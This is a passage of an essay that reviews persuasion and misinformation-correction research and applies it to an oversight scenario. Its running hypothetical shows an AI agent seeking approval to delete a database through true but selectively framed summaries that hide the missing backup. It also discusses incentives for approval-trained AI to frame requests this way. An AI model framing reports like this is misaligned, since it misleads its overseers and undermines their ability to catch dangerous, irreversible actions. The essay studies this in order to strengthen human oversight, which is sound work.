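If an experiment uses only one message of each kind, a difference in persuasiveness may arise because one text is better written, not because it answers objections. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) used 17 messages in *Testing a model of message sidedness* to address this problem. They were checking the results of an earlier meta-analysis and found the same ranking, with refutational two-sided messages the most persuasive and non-refutational two-sided messages the least. The effects were consistent across the messages.

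### How much the choice matters

In the wider literature, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The studies covered 30 writing choices, such as whether to tell a story or cite statistics, and whether to use humour. The typical choice made a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or a gap of about three points on an IQ scale.

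The average effect in comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages was −0.002, or practically zero, when both kinds of two-sided message were pooled. O'Keefe and Hoeken's 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study of the same kind would probably fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. (A confidence interval is narrower because it estimates only where the average lies.) If half the managers approved the one-sided request, a new study might plausibly find that anywhere from 28% to 71% approved the two-sided one.

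Part of that spread comes from pooling two kinds of message with opposite average effects, but those averages are only 0.13 apart, too little to account for a range 0.55 wide. Most of the variation must come from other things, such as the topic, the audience, or how good the answers to the objections were. Only 15 of the 30 choices had enough studies to check whether effects were more consistent under narrower conditions. For those 15, O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 93 results, each for a single condition such as a particular medium or type of audience, and in 90 the prediction interval still included both positive and negative values.

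So these averages do not let anyone predict that a particular request will gain from answering objections. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that their figures compare two versions of a message and do not measure how persuasive either one is, so the averages do not show that the messages themselves are weak. The difference between the Army programmes was zero, for example, yet each raised the share of soldiers who expected a long war by more than 20 points.

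Only two of the 30 choices had a prediction interval entirely above zero. One was a sales technique that briefly confuses people before the pitch. The other was giving more evidence, which had an average correlation of 0.225 and a prediction interval from 0.040 to 0.395. The result for evidence is more relevant to AI than the small average for sidedness, because an agent can add evidence to a request with almost no effort, unlike a human adviser, who has to go and find it.

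### Two versions of the same request

Suppose the agent at the appliance company could send the manager either of two requests. This is the one-sided version:

> Please approve permanent deletion of the old database. It costs $4,000 a month, its maker no longer fixes its security flaws, and 99.6% of the records are already in the new database.

The refutational version has three more sentences:

> Please approve permanent deletion of the old database. It costs $4,000 a month, its maker no longer fixes its security flaws, and 99.6% of the records are already in the new database. You may be concerned about the other 0.4%. The new database rejected them because one field was blank. If any of these customers contact us, staff can create a new record for them.

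Every sentence in both versions of the request is true. The blank field is the date a warranty claim was closed, and it is blank because most of those claims are still open. In the longer version, the agent raises an objection it can answer but still doesn't mention that there is no backup. The longer version looks more balanced than the shorter one, but it is still one-sided framing.

The adviser now tells the manager that some records are missing and that most of them belong to customers with open warranty claims. This is news to her if she has read the short version, but if she has read the long one, she may feel that the agent has already dealt with the missing records and think the adviser is fussing over a settled point.

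The earlier Bayesian example, with three facts on each side and a balanced judgment of 50%, shows how much this could weaken the adviser's rebuttal. The manager was 89% confident because she thought the agent's three favourable facts were a fair sample. Suppose the agent also mentions one unfavourable fact and persuades her that it doesn't matter. She stays at 89% and has more reason to think the sample is fair. When the adviser then presents all three unfavourable facts, she counts only the two that the agent left out, and her confidence falls to 67%. If the agent's request had been one-sided, she would have counted all three and returned to 50%.

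If the agent had mentioned the unfavourable fact without answering it, she would have started at 80%, and the adviser's other two facts would have brought her to 50%. An unanswered objection lowers her confidence before the adviser speaks, which fits the finding that non-refutational messages persuade slightly less. So an AI system trained to win approvals would have a small incentive to answer objections or leave them out, and none to state them without an answer.

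The manager's reaction to learning that there is no backup is harder to predict. The soldiers who noticed that Soviet help was missing thought less of the programme that seemed to cover both sides. The manager might likewise think less of an agent that discussed the risks but left out the worst one. The adviser could encourage this reaction by reporting that there is no backup and pointing out that the agent didn't mention it. However, the opposing programme in Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment also contained new arguments, and the two-sided programme still kept most of its influence. Those arguments concerned a forecast that no single fact could settle, whereas the lack of a backup nearly settles whether to delete a database today. I expect news of the missing backup to sway the manager, but neither experiment tested an omission that serious.

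Objections in an AI's summary are thus weak evidence that the summary is balanced. Giannouris and colleagues found that models mentioned nearly all the adverse facts even when the models tilted their summaries towards an institution's goal. A manager learns more by asking who chose the objections and whether they include the strongest one.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after victory in Europe. In both Army programmes, the commentator had told soldiers to expect at least two years of war, so those who moved towards this view became less accurate. The two-sided programme persuaded more of the optimists, and so misled more of them. The forecast was reasonable on the public evidence, since the atomic bomb was still secret, and most military experts agreed with it. But the researchers counted movement towards the forecast as success, whether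 or not the forecast was right.

Later research has mostly used similar measures. The studies that O'Keefe and Hoeken collected measured changes in beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and counted a change as persuasion if it moved toward the speaker's position. A refutational message could therefore score well even if it gave a glib answer to a weak objection.

O'Keefe finds it encouraging that good argument and effective persuasion overlap. Besides answering objections, speakers tend to persuade more when they name their sources, state their conclusion openly and spell out their reasoning. Strong arguments also gain a larger advantage over weak ones when people examine them closely. If the agent's answer about the missing records were sound, the manager would be right to hold on to it when the adviser raised the records again. But a glib answer could also make her stubborn. To tell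 these cases apart, an experimenter would have to vary whether the answer is sound, add a rebuttal, and compare the resulting judgments with those of people who heard both sides evenly from the start.

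## Experiments with opposing cases in legal disputes

Psychologists who study juries have come close to running that experiment. In a trial, one advocate makes a case, another answers it, and people who saw none of the events decide, much as the manager decides after hearing the agent and the adviser. In a mock trial, volunteers read or watch a shortened case and give a verdict. The researchers control who hears which side and when, and sometimes the quality of the first side's evidence.

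### Predicting a jury from one side's case

Brenner and colleagues measured how much one side's case sways people who know they have heard only one side. They gave 137 students six disputes adapted from real civil, criminal and child custody cases. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a store manager had him handcuffed for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor. Everyone read a neutral paragraph of background. Some students acted as jurors and also read both sides' arguments. The others read one side's arguments or neither side's, and guessed how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

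The design made it easy to allow for the missing side. The instructions said repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides, and neither side's arguments contained any facts that were not in the background. Anyone who read the union representative's case could have guessed the drugstore's reply, which was that the union contract let the manager keep him off the shop floor. The guesses still leaned towards whichever side people had read:

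| Arguments read | Average guess (votes for the plaintiff out of 20) | Average width of the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| Both sides' | 11.3 | 11.1 |

The last column measures confidence. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, so a narrower range means more confidence. Students who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges, although they should have been less sure because they didn't know what the other side would argue. Brenner and colleagues think this is because one side's case is consistent, which makes people confident. The ranges of students with partial information also narrowed as they went from case to case, while those of the jurors widened. A manager who reads one agent summary after another may become overconfident in the same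 way.

The lean was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, although six cases are too few to be sure of this. The lean also appeared when 203 other students watched actors deliver four-minute closing arguments in two of the disputes. On average, students guessed 12.6 votes after hearing the plaintiff's lawyer, 7.7 after hearing the defendant's and 9.9 after hearing both. The two one-sided groups differed by 4.9 votes, compared with 3.6 for the written versions of the same disputes, so longer, spoken arguments may sway people more.

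These figures measure the effect of one-sided framing before any rebuttal. Only the jurors saw a reply. Half of them read the plaintiff's case first, and half read the defendant's first. The order had no reliable effect on their predictions, which fits Miller and Campbell's result for cases heard back to back, but the first experiment had only 34 jurors.

### Rating the side one has not heard

Brenner and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't need a second speaker. They gave 149 students one side of each of two disputes. Before guessing the vote, half rated on a five-point scale whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had just read. The guesses of students who had read opposite sides differed by an average of 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 votes with it.

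The students did not have to think of any specific counterarguments. On average they rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker (2.8, where 3 means equal), so the problem seems to have been that they didn't consider it unless asked. A manager could ask herself the same question in a few seconds. It might make her less impressed by the agent's three reasons, but the students already had all the facts of their dispute, whereas she wouldn't learn from the question that there is no backup.

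A similar exercise failed when *It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) asked some of 306 mock jurors to play devil's advocate by writing down the problems with each piece of evidence in a murder case. Their views of the evidence still shifted towards the verdict they were leaning towards, as much as other jurors' did. These jurors were forming their own verdict from evidence on both sides, whereas Brenner's students were predicting other people's votes. The manager also has to reach her own decision, so Brenner's question may not work for her.

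### When a weak rebuttal helps the first speaker

A hurried adviser may make a weak case, which can be worse than saying nothing. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports four experiments in which people heard two sides of a dispute. Some of the second cases supported their own side only weakly when people judged them independently. Hearing one of these cases second often made people more confident in the first side. This was more likely when the first case was strong, so a weak objection may backfire when it follows an agent's polished summary.

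This is an example of the weak evidence effect, in which weak support for a conclusion makes people believe it less. The belief-adjustment model can't produce it when people sort evidence into "for" and "against", because any evidence for a side then helps that side a little. McKenzie and colleagues propose that people expect each side to give a biased summary, and therefore set a minimum strength that a case has to reach. A case below the minimum counts against its own side. In a simple version of the model,

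$$\text{new belief} = \text{old belief} + \eta\,(s - R)$$

where $s$ is the strength of the new case, $R$ is the minimum and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the manager is 30% confident that deletion is a mistake, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the adviser's case has a strength of 0.2. If $R$ is 0, her confidence that it is a mistake rises to 40%. If $R$ is 0.3, it falls to 25%. When McKenzie and colleagues made it clear that a weak case was unbiased, it moved people in the intended direction, which suggests that an adviser with no stake in the decision can afford to raise a small point.

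Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, offer a reason why weak evidence backfires. Listeners who expect a speaker to use the best evidence available can infer from a weak argument that there is nothing better. To test this, the researchers devised a game called the Stick Contest, in which two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge can't. One contestant wins a reward if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. A six-inch stick picked at random would be slight evidence that the average is above five inches, but a contestant trying to prove that would presumably have shown a nine-inch stick if there were one.

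The 723 participants first predicted which stick each contestant would show from a sample set, and then played the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw a weak stick, their belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The others averaged 50.1, so the weak stick did not backfire with them.

The minimum-strength model does not predict this difference between the groups. But Barnett and colleagues did not control what people expected, so the groups may have differed in some other way, such as how carefully they thought about the game. Their model also fitted the data only slightly better than the minimum-strength model.

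The same inference can be worked through for the manager. Suppose the agent's summary has left her 70% confident that deletion is right. She thinks that a careful check could turn up two kinds of problem, independently of each other:

| Problem | Chance if deletion is right | Chance if deletion is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a monthly report that will stop working | 40% | 60% |
| Serious, such as a missing backup | 10% | 80% |

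The adviser mentions only the monthly report. If she takes this at face value, she multiplies the odds in favour of deletion by 40/60, and her confidence falls to 61%. But if she assumes that the adviser also checked for serious problems and would have mentioned one, she multiplies the odds by a further 90/20, and her confidence rises to 88%. If the balanced judgment is 50%, the residual framing effect is then about 1.9, so the rebuttal has nearly doubled the influence of the agent's summary.

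Her reasoning is valid, but it misleads her if the adviser never checked for a backup. The adviser can prevent the mistake by saying "I have only looked at the reports", because she then has no reason to go above 61%.

Another explanation doesn't involve the speaker's motives. Medical Xpress (2011) describes research by Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman, who found that people given one weak cause of an outcome focus on it and neglect other causes. People given no cause think of their own, which are probably more convincing. The effect persisted when real money was at stake. On this account, a manager who hears only about the monthly report may stop thinking about what else could go wrong, even if she has no view about how thoroughly the adviser looked.

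### Opposing expert witnesses

In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court named contrary evidence as one of the safeguards against bad science in court. An opposing expert could help jurors recognise which scientific evidence is flawed, as the court hoped, or might only make them trust all of it less. Researchers call the first effect sensitivity and the second scepticism. Suppose a manager approves 80% of both sound and unsound requests, and an adviser's objections bring both figures down to 50%. She has become more sceptical but no better at telling the requests apart. The same distinction matters when two AIs debate before a human judge.

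Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested this safeguard in two studies that Scobie (2018) reviews. In the first, a defence expert in a child abuse trial cited research showing that leading questions make children's testimony inaccurate. The researchers varied whether the cited study was well designed. Some mock jurors then heard a prosecution expert, who in some versions explained the study's flaws or admitted that it had none. Jurors who heard the prosecution expert gave more guilty verdicts and trusted the defence expert less, whether or not the cited study was sound.

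The second study used a civil sexual harassment case, and this time jurors showed some sensitivity to flaws in the research. They rated the plaintiff's research lowest when it was flawed and the opposing expert explained why. But this pattern explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the strength of the evidence, and it didn't extend to the verdict. The mere presence of an opposing expert made jurors less likely to find for the plaintiff. Levett (2005) concluded in her dissertation, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, that the safeguard was ineffective in its current form and that the improvements she had tried needed more research.

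A visual aid seems to help jurors judge an expert's study. Scobie describes a 2015 experiment by Angela Jones and Kovera in which some jurors also saw a flow chart of what makes an experiment valid. Of these jurors, 71% judged correctly whether the expert's study was sound, compared with 49% to 58% in the other groups. Their verdicts still didn't depend on whether the study was sound. An adviser might do better to show the manager a checklist for a safe deletion, with "backup exists" left unticked, than to tell her that the agent's summary is unreliable. But understanding the flaw better may not be enough to change her decision.

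Other experiments have found that an opposing expert can undo much of the first expert's effect. In one by Joseph Eastwood and Jiana Caldwell, a prosecution expert overstated what a match between two hairs proved. Half of the mock jurors who heard only this expert voted guilty, compared with 21% of those who also heard a defence expert explain the limits of hair comparison. A judge's instructions covering the same limits had no effect.

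Scobie's own experiment, which used an expert who compared faces in security footage, included a group that heard no expert. In that group, 16.7% voted guilty, compared with 56.2% of those who heard only the prosecution's expert and 34.3% of those who also heard a defence expert reply. Measured against the group with no expert, the residual framing effect is about 0.45, so the reply removed a little over half of the prosecution expert's influence. But only 67 people heard an expert, and the confidence interval for the defence expert's total effect on verdicts included zero.

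Neither experiment had a version in which the first expert's evidence was sound, so neither could show whether jurors had become better at telling good evidence from bad. Scobie argues that this matters less for methods such as facial comparison, because the whole field lacks proper validation and jurors ought to doubt all of it. But if an AI agent's requests are mostly sound, general doubt would lead the manager to refuse many good requests in order to stop a few bad ones.

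### Hearing the defence at once or after a delay

Jurors start to interpret evidence before they have heard all of it. Carbone reviews experiments by Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak in which people rated pieces of evidence separately, and later as parts of one ambiguous trial. As people began to lean towards a verdict, they saw evidence for it as stronger and evidence against it as weaker. They split about evenly between guilty and not guilty, yet nearly all were highly confident. The 306 jurors in Carbone's own study also misremembered their original ratings as close to their final ones. The manager may therefore misjudge how much the agent's summary has influenced her.

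If early leanings affect how people judge later evidence, a rebuttal should work better before those leanings form. Carbone tested this with another 276 mock jurors, who read a prosecutor's account of a murder. One group next read the defence's account, and then six pieces of evidence, three incriminating and three exonerating. The other group read and rated the evidence before seeing the defence's account. At the end, everyone gave a verdict and rated how strongly each piece pointed to guilt, from −7 to 7.

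Timing made little difference. The share voting guilty was 38% when the defence came immediately and 36% when it came later. People who acquitted rated the evidence as slightly more favourable to the defendant when the defence came immediately (−1.66 against −1.19), but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09; the usual threshold is 0.05). Among people who convicted, the average ratings were almost identical. Across all participants, the difference was not statistically significant.

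The marginal result also comes from dividing people by their verdict, which they gave after reading the defence's account. If the timing changed some verdicts, the two groups of acquitters may have been different kinds of people. The delay was short, since most people finished the whole task in about 25 minutes. The experiment provides little support for rushing a rebuttal to the manager within minutes, and it didn't test a delay of a day or a week.

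### Students, judges and managers

Most of these volunteers were students with nothing at stake. Professionals might do better, though the evidence on judges and lawyers isn't encouraging. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera recounts experiments in which judges read about an expert's planned testimony and decided whether to admit it. They were about as likely to admit it whether the research behind it was sound or flawed. Of the lawyers who read the same material, 95% wanted to exclude the testimony, and the lawyers questioned the design of the good study as often as that of the bad ones. They seem to have been sceptical because of their role and unable to tell good studies from bad.

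Carbone ran a version of his murder case with nine public defenders and found no significant drift in how they saw the evidence. Years of looking for holes in prosecution cases may have protected them, but nine people are too few to tell. These professionals also judged either matters outside their training or a case invented for the experiment. By contrast, a manager who has run database migrations may know to ask about backups even if the agent's summary omits them.

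Most mock jurors also decide alone, without asking questions. Scobie describes an experiment by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Kaye Wakabayashi in which panels watched experts disagree about traces of bomb residue and then debated the competing explanations. Panel members made fewer errors about the evidence afterwards. No panel heard just one expert, so the experiment can't show how much the disagreement itself helped. It does suggest that the manager would benefit from discussing a contested deletion with a colleague.

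The biggest difference between Brenner's students and the manager is probably the neutral background the students were given. They all had the facts of the dispute before they read either side's arguments, and they knew the arguments were one-sided. The manager gets most of her facts from the agent, which doesn't tell her what it has left out. She would be closer to the students' position if she could also see the migration software's own list of rejected records and the current contents of the backup folder.

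## Experiments on correcting a belief after it has formed

If an agent makes a false claim, the adviser has to correct it as well as supply the missing information. But the claim may still affect people's reasoning after the correction, often even though they clearly remember being corrected. This is called the continued influence effect.

### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the best-known demonstration in 1994. Their earlier report, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), describes two experiments with the same story. Students read a booklet of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. A fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet's wiring. A police investigator then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages mention thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Near the end, the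 same investigator writes that the closet had been empty.

After a memory test and a ten-minute distraction, the students answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers consistent with paint and gas being present.

In the first experiment, with 61 students, those who read the correction gave an average of 3.40 such answers. Those who never read a correction gave 3.88, and the difference was not statistically significant. A third group read that the closet was empty from the start and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. They gave only 1.13, although 80% of them remembered what the shop sold. Measured against this group, about 83% of the claim's effect remained after the correction, even though 80% of the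 students who read the correction recalled it. The claim showed up mainly when students had to explain the details. When the researchers asked outright what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas.

The second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether a correction works better when it comes with another cause. Some students read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums in the storage hall.

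| What students read | Answers that fitted the paint and gas | Direct mentions of the paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| The same, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| The same, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Closet empty from the start, signs of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The plain correction again did almost nothing, while the correction that mentioned arson removed about three-quarters of the claim's effect on inferences ($r \approx 0.23$, with the last group as the baseline). But students who read about the arson still brought up the paint and gas nearly as often as those who read no correction.

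Some readers may have sensibly doubted the correction. Paint and gas would explain oily smoke and explosions much better than envelopes and photocopiers do, so a careful reader might suspect that the investigator's second message was wrong. Signs of arson remove that reason for doubt, because gasoline also makes smoke and flames. Counting answers cannot distinguish readers who doubted the correction from readers who accepted it but failed to apply it.

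The original estimate of the effect was probably also too high. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment online in French with 44 people. Participants answered six questions by dividing ten points among four answers to each. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave the paint-and-gas answers 21.7 of the 60 points. Those who had never read the claim gave them 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would give. The difference is a Cohen's d of 0.69, less than half the 1.52 in the 1994 experiment. Because the sample was small, the confidence interval is wide, from 0.08 to 1.29.

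An adviser correcting a false claim about a backup could apply the arson result by explaining how the mistake arose. If the adviser says only "There is no backup," the manager is left wondering why the agent reported one. Adding "The backup job started on Tuesday and stopped when the disk filled up" would explain the mistaken report.

### A gap in the story or a failure of memory

One explanation of continued influence is that readers build a mental model of events as they read. If the paint and gas explain the fire in that model, removing them leaves the fire with no good cause. People may prefer a complete story with a false part to an incomplete one, so they revise the model only partly. This explains why an alternative cause helps. It also explains why the shop across the street had so little influence, because students remembered its paint but their account of the fire didn't depend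 on it.

The other explanation, described in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, is that two memories compete during recall. A question about explosions brings the gas cylinders to mind automatically, while remembering that the closet was empty takes effort. Someone who can recite the correction when asked about it may still fail to think of it when asked about something else. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) provide evidence for this view in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*. People were very good at revising their beliefs immediately after a correction but rarely sustained the change, and memory failure predicted the return of the old belief.

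Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the two explanations against each other in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. They had 435 people read a news report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish. One source blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each source was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger with a record of errors. Half the participants learned which kind of source it was just before each statement, and the others learned it only after reading the statement and answering questions about how they understood the situation. Everyone rated their agreement with the accusation 45 minutes later.

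A credible accuser strengthened the accusation's lasting influence and a credible corrector weakened it, but only when people learned the source beforehand rather than afterwards. If the problem were only one of recall, knowing that the accuser was unreliable should have helped people judge the accusation regardless of when they learned it. The result therefore favours the mental-model explanation, though not exclusively, because the corrector's credibility also had an effect that the measured models did not account for. The researchers had also asked people to spell out their interpretation before revealing the source, which may have made that interpretation harder to change.

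People who knew nothing about the accuser believed the accusation about as readily as people who knew it came from a credible journalist. A manager who does not know an agent's track record may likewise trust it by default. If an adviser later tells her that the agent often makes mistakes, this might do little to change her beliefs unless the adviser also rebuts the conclusions she has drawn.

### How much influence survives on average

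Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and measured three effects:

| Effect | Groups compared | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | People who heard the claim and people who did not | 2.41 to 3.08 |
| Debunking | People who heard a correction and people who heard only the claim | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Persistence | People who heard the claim and a correction and people who heard neither | 0.75 to 1.06 |

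These effects are very large. A d of 2.41 means that the average person who heard the claim believed it more strongly than about 99% of those who did not hear it. This is less surprising given the material. According to *Debunking study suggests ways to counter misinformation and correct 'fake news'* (2017), the samples came from only 20 experiments in eight research reports, on subjects such as robberies and the warehouse fire. Readers of an invented story have no other source of information about it, so nearly all of them believe what they read.

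Dividing persistence by the misinformation effect suggests that about a third of the claim's influence survived the correction. Subtracting the debunking effect from the misinformation effect suggests that more than half did. The two results would match if the same people had supplied all three figures, but different studies measured different effects, so the figures support only a rough range.

Beliefs persisted more, and debunking worked less well, when people had come up with reasons to support the claim. This fits Haugtvedt and Wegener's finding that thinking carefully about a first message makes people resist a second one. If the manager has already explained to her boss why the deletion is safe, the adviser has to answer her reasons as well as the agent's.

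More detailed corrections were associated with more debunking but also, to the researchers' surprise, with more persistence of the misinformation. In a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, co-author Kathleen Hall Jamieson described a bare denial or brief explanation as largely ineffective. The link with persistence is a correlation across studies, so the detail may not have caused it. Researchers may, for example, have written more detailed corrections for claims that were harder to dislodge.

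Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, reached a far smaller estimate. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, the claim's remaining effect after correction was equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, or a d of about 0.1, and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original claim. They worked worse when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when time had passed before the correction. A correction might therefore work best coming from the agent itself, if the adviser can get it to send the manager a revised summary.

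The two estimates probably differ partly because the studies used different kinds of claims. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found that corrections had an average effect of r = 0.48 for claims that researchers had invented and r = 0.14 for claims already in circulation. The first converts to a d of about 1.1, close to Chan and colleagues' debunking effect, and the second to about 0.3. An invented claim is easy to implant and comparatively easy to remove, so the correction's effect and the belief that remains after it can both be large.

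Selective publication may also inflate the average effects of both correction and persistence. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) examined a later collection of studies and found signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish failures, while those who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little persists. Only 28% of the experiments in that collection measured both effects.

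In their reply, the two researchers defended their 2023 meta-analysis of science misinformation, which had reported that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful. They had counted correction as positive and persistence as negative, then averaged the two. Suppose a false claim raises the manager's confidence from 50 to 70, and a correction brings it down to 60. The correction scores +10, the persistence scores −10, and the average is zero, although the correction removed half the claim's influence. A score of zero on this measure therefore corresponds to a residual effect of 0.5.

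Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that pooling the correction and persistence effects had produced the null result. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated them and found a d of 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence, but advised against citing either number because the studies are too different for an average to mean much. That warning applies to the other meta-analyses too. They all show that corrections help and that some of the misinformation's effect usually remains, but they can't be used to estimate how much will remain for a particular claim.

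### Repetition, fluency and the fear of backfire

People are more inclined to believe a statement they have encountered before. In a 1977 experiment, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings of repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of new statements did not rise. Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies in 2010 and found an effect of about d = 0.4 when comparing ratings of the same statement at its first and second encounter, and about d = 0.5 when comparing repeated statements with new ones.

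The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement seem truer is processing fluency, the ease with which people read or recall something. A repeated statement is easier to take in, and people mistake the ease for a sign of truth. Legibility can also increase fluency. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true if its colour made it easy to read against the background.

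An agent's summary can gain credibility in both ways, since it is usually clear and may repeat what the manager read in earlier updates. By the time she reads that 99.6% of the records have moved, she may have seen the figure every day for a week. But these experiments mostly used trivia that people couldn't check, whereas a manager who can open the database can check the figure instead of relying on how easy the summary is to read.

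If familiarity makes a claim seem true, a rebuttal that repeats the claim might strengthen belief in it, because people could remember the claim but forget that it was called false. Researchers call this a familiarity backfire effect. A 2017 study of vaccine myths by Sara Pluviano and colleagues appeared to find it, but Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson tried to replicate the result in *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation* and found no backfire from either familiarity or fear.

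Repeating a claim while correcting it may make the correction more effective. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an experiment that tracked readers' eye movements, corrections that explicitly reminded readers of a claim reduced its influence more than corrections that didn't. Readers who got the reminder also recalled the correction better. The reminder probably makes clear which belief has to change.

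Some guides recommend a "truth sandwich", which states the facts before and after the myth. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* compared this with stating the myth first, in two experiments with 1,046 participants. Both formats were highly effective, and the sandwich had no detectable advantage. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion after four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. An adviser can therefore quote the agent's claim and answer it without worrying much about the format.

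The risk may be greater for someone who has never encountered the claim. In two experiments reported in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2019), some people read a version of the warehouse story that left out the original claim but included its correction, which mentioned a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders". They referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read both the claim and the correction. Laurent and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the correction planted the idea in people who had never heard it or that it worked completely on those who had. Until we know which is right, an adviser has little reason to rebut arguments that the agent never made.

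### Corrections before, during and after a claim

In 2021, Nadia Brashier and colleagues tested whether the timing of a correction matters. Across two experiments, 2,683 people read true and false news headlines from social media. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some immediately after it, while a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone judged the accuracy of the same headlines without tags.

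Tags shown after a headline worked best, reducing the number of headlines people misjudged by about 25% compared with the control group. The reduction was about 9% for tags shown alongside the headline and about 6% for tags shown before it. One plausible reason is that people who read a headline first form their own view, so the tag acts as feedback, which is easier to remember than a label on something they have not yet considered.

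This favours letting the manager read the agent's request before the adviser comments, but it doesn't favour a long wait. All the tags appeared within seconds of the headline, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective after a time lag. That seems to conflict with the order experiments, where a delay between two messages usually helped the second. The difference may lie in what people do with the first message. An argument for a policy tends to fade, whereas people can build further conclusions on a factual claim, and those may last after they have forgotten the claim itself. A headline with a tag also gives people very little to build on, so the experiment is a poor guide to a whole week of updates from an agent. (A tag before a headline also differs from prebunking, which teaches people to answer a weakened form of an argument.)

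### When a discredited message regains its force

During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield showed soldiers an Army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The film's effect on opinions was larger after nine weeks. The researchers called this delayed increase a sleeper effect, and suspected that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because of its source, then forgotten the source and remembered the content.

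Later experiments complicated this explanation, because people could often still name the unreliable source when their opinions shifted. Hovland and his colleagues then proposed that people remembered both the source and the message but no longer thought of one when they thought of the other. In 17 later experiments, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found that the effect appeared mostly when people learned of the source's unreliability after the message. They proposed that the message and the discrediting information have similar influence at first, but the influence of the discrediting information fades faster.

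Suppose the agent's summary raises the manager's confidence from 50 to 70, and the adviser's warning that the agent is unreliable lowers it back to 50. A month later, the summary keeps half its effect and the warning only a fifth, so her confidence is 56, even though nobody has given her a new reason to delete anything. The numbers are invented, but the timing matches the schedule that produced primacy in Miller and Campbell's trial.

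A 1973 review concluded that the sleeper effect was so unreliable that researchers would do better to assume it did not exist. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available studies and found that persuasion did grow over time when both the arguments and the discrediting information had made a strong first impression. It grew more when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned about the source after the message.

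All of these conditions hold when a busy manager studies a persuasive summary and then hears that the agent that wrote it is unreliable. An adviser correcting the manager's belief would do better to rebut the summary's arguments than to criticize the agent's reputation.

### Nothing to retract

Nearly all of these experiments concern a false statement, but the agent in the original example didn't make one. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* distinguishes a retraction, which only states that a claim is wrong, from a refutation, which also supplies an alternative explanation. Here the adviser has no false claim to retract and no false explanation to replace.

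On the mental-model account, this could make the framing harder to undo. Removing the paint and gas from the warehouse story leaves an obvious gap, but learning that there is no backup removes nothing from the agent's story of a nearly finished migration. The manager can accept that fact without working it into the story, and keep the story. But the adviser's facts may also be easier to accept because she doesn't have to give up a belief. The recall account makes no clear prediction either. When she remembers the agent's three reasons, she has no correction to recall, only other facts to weigh against them.

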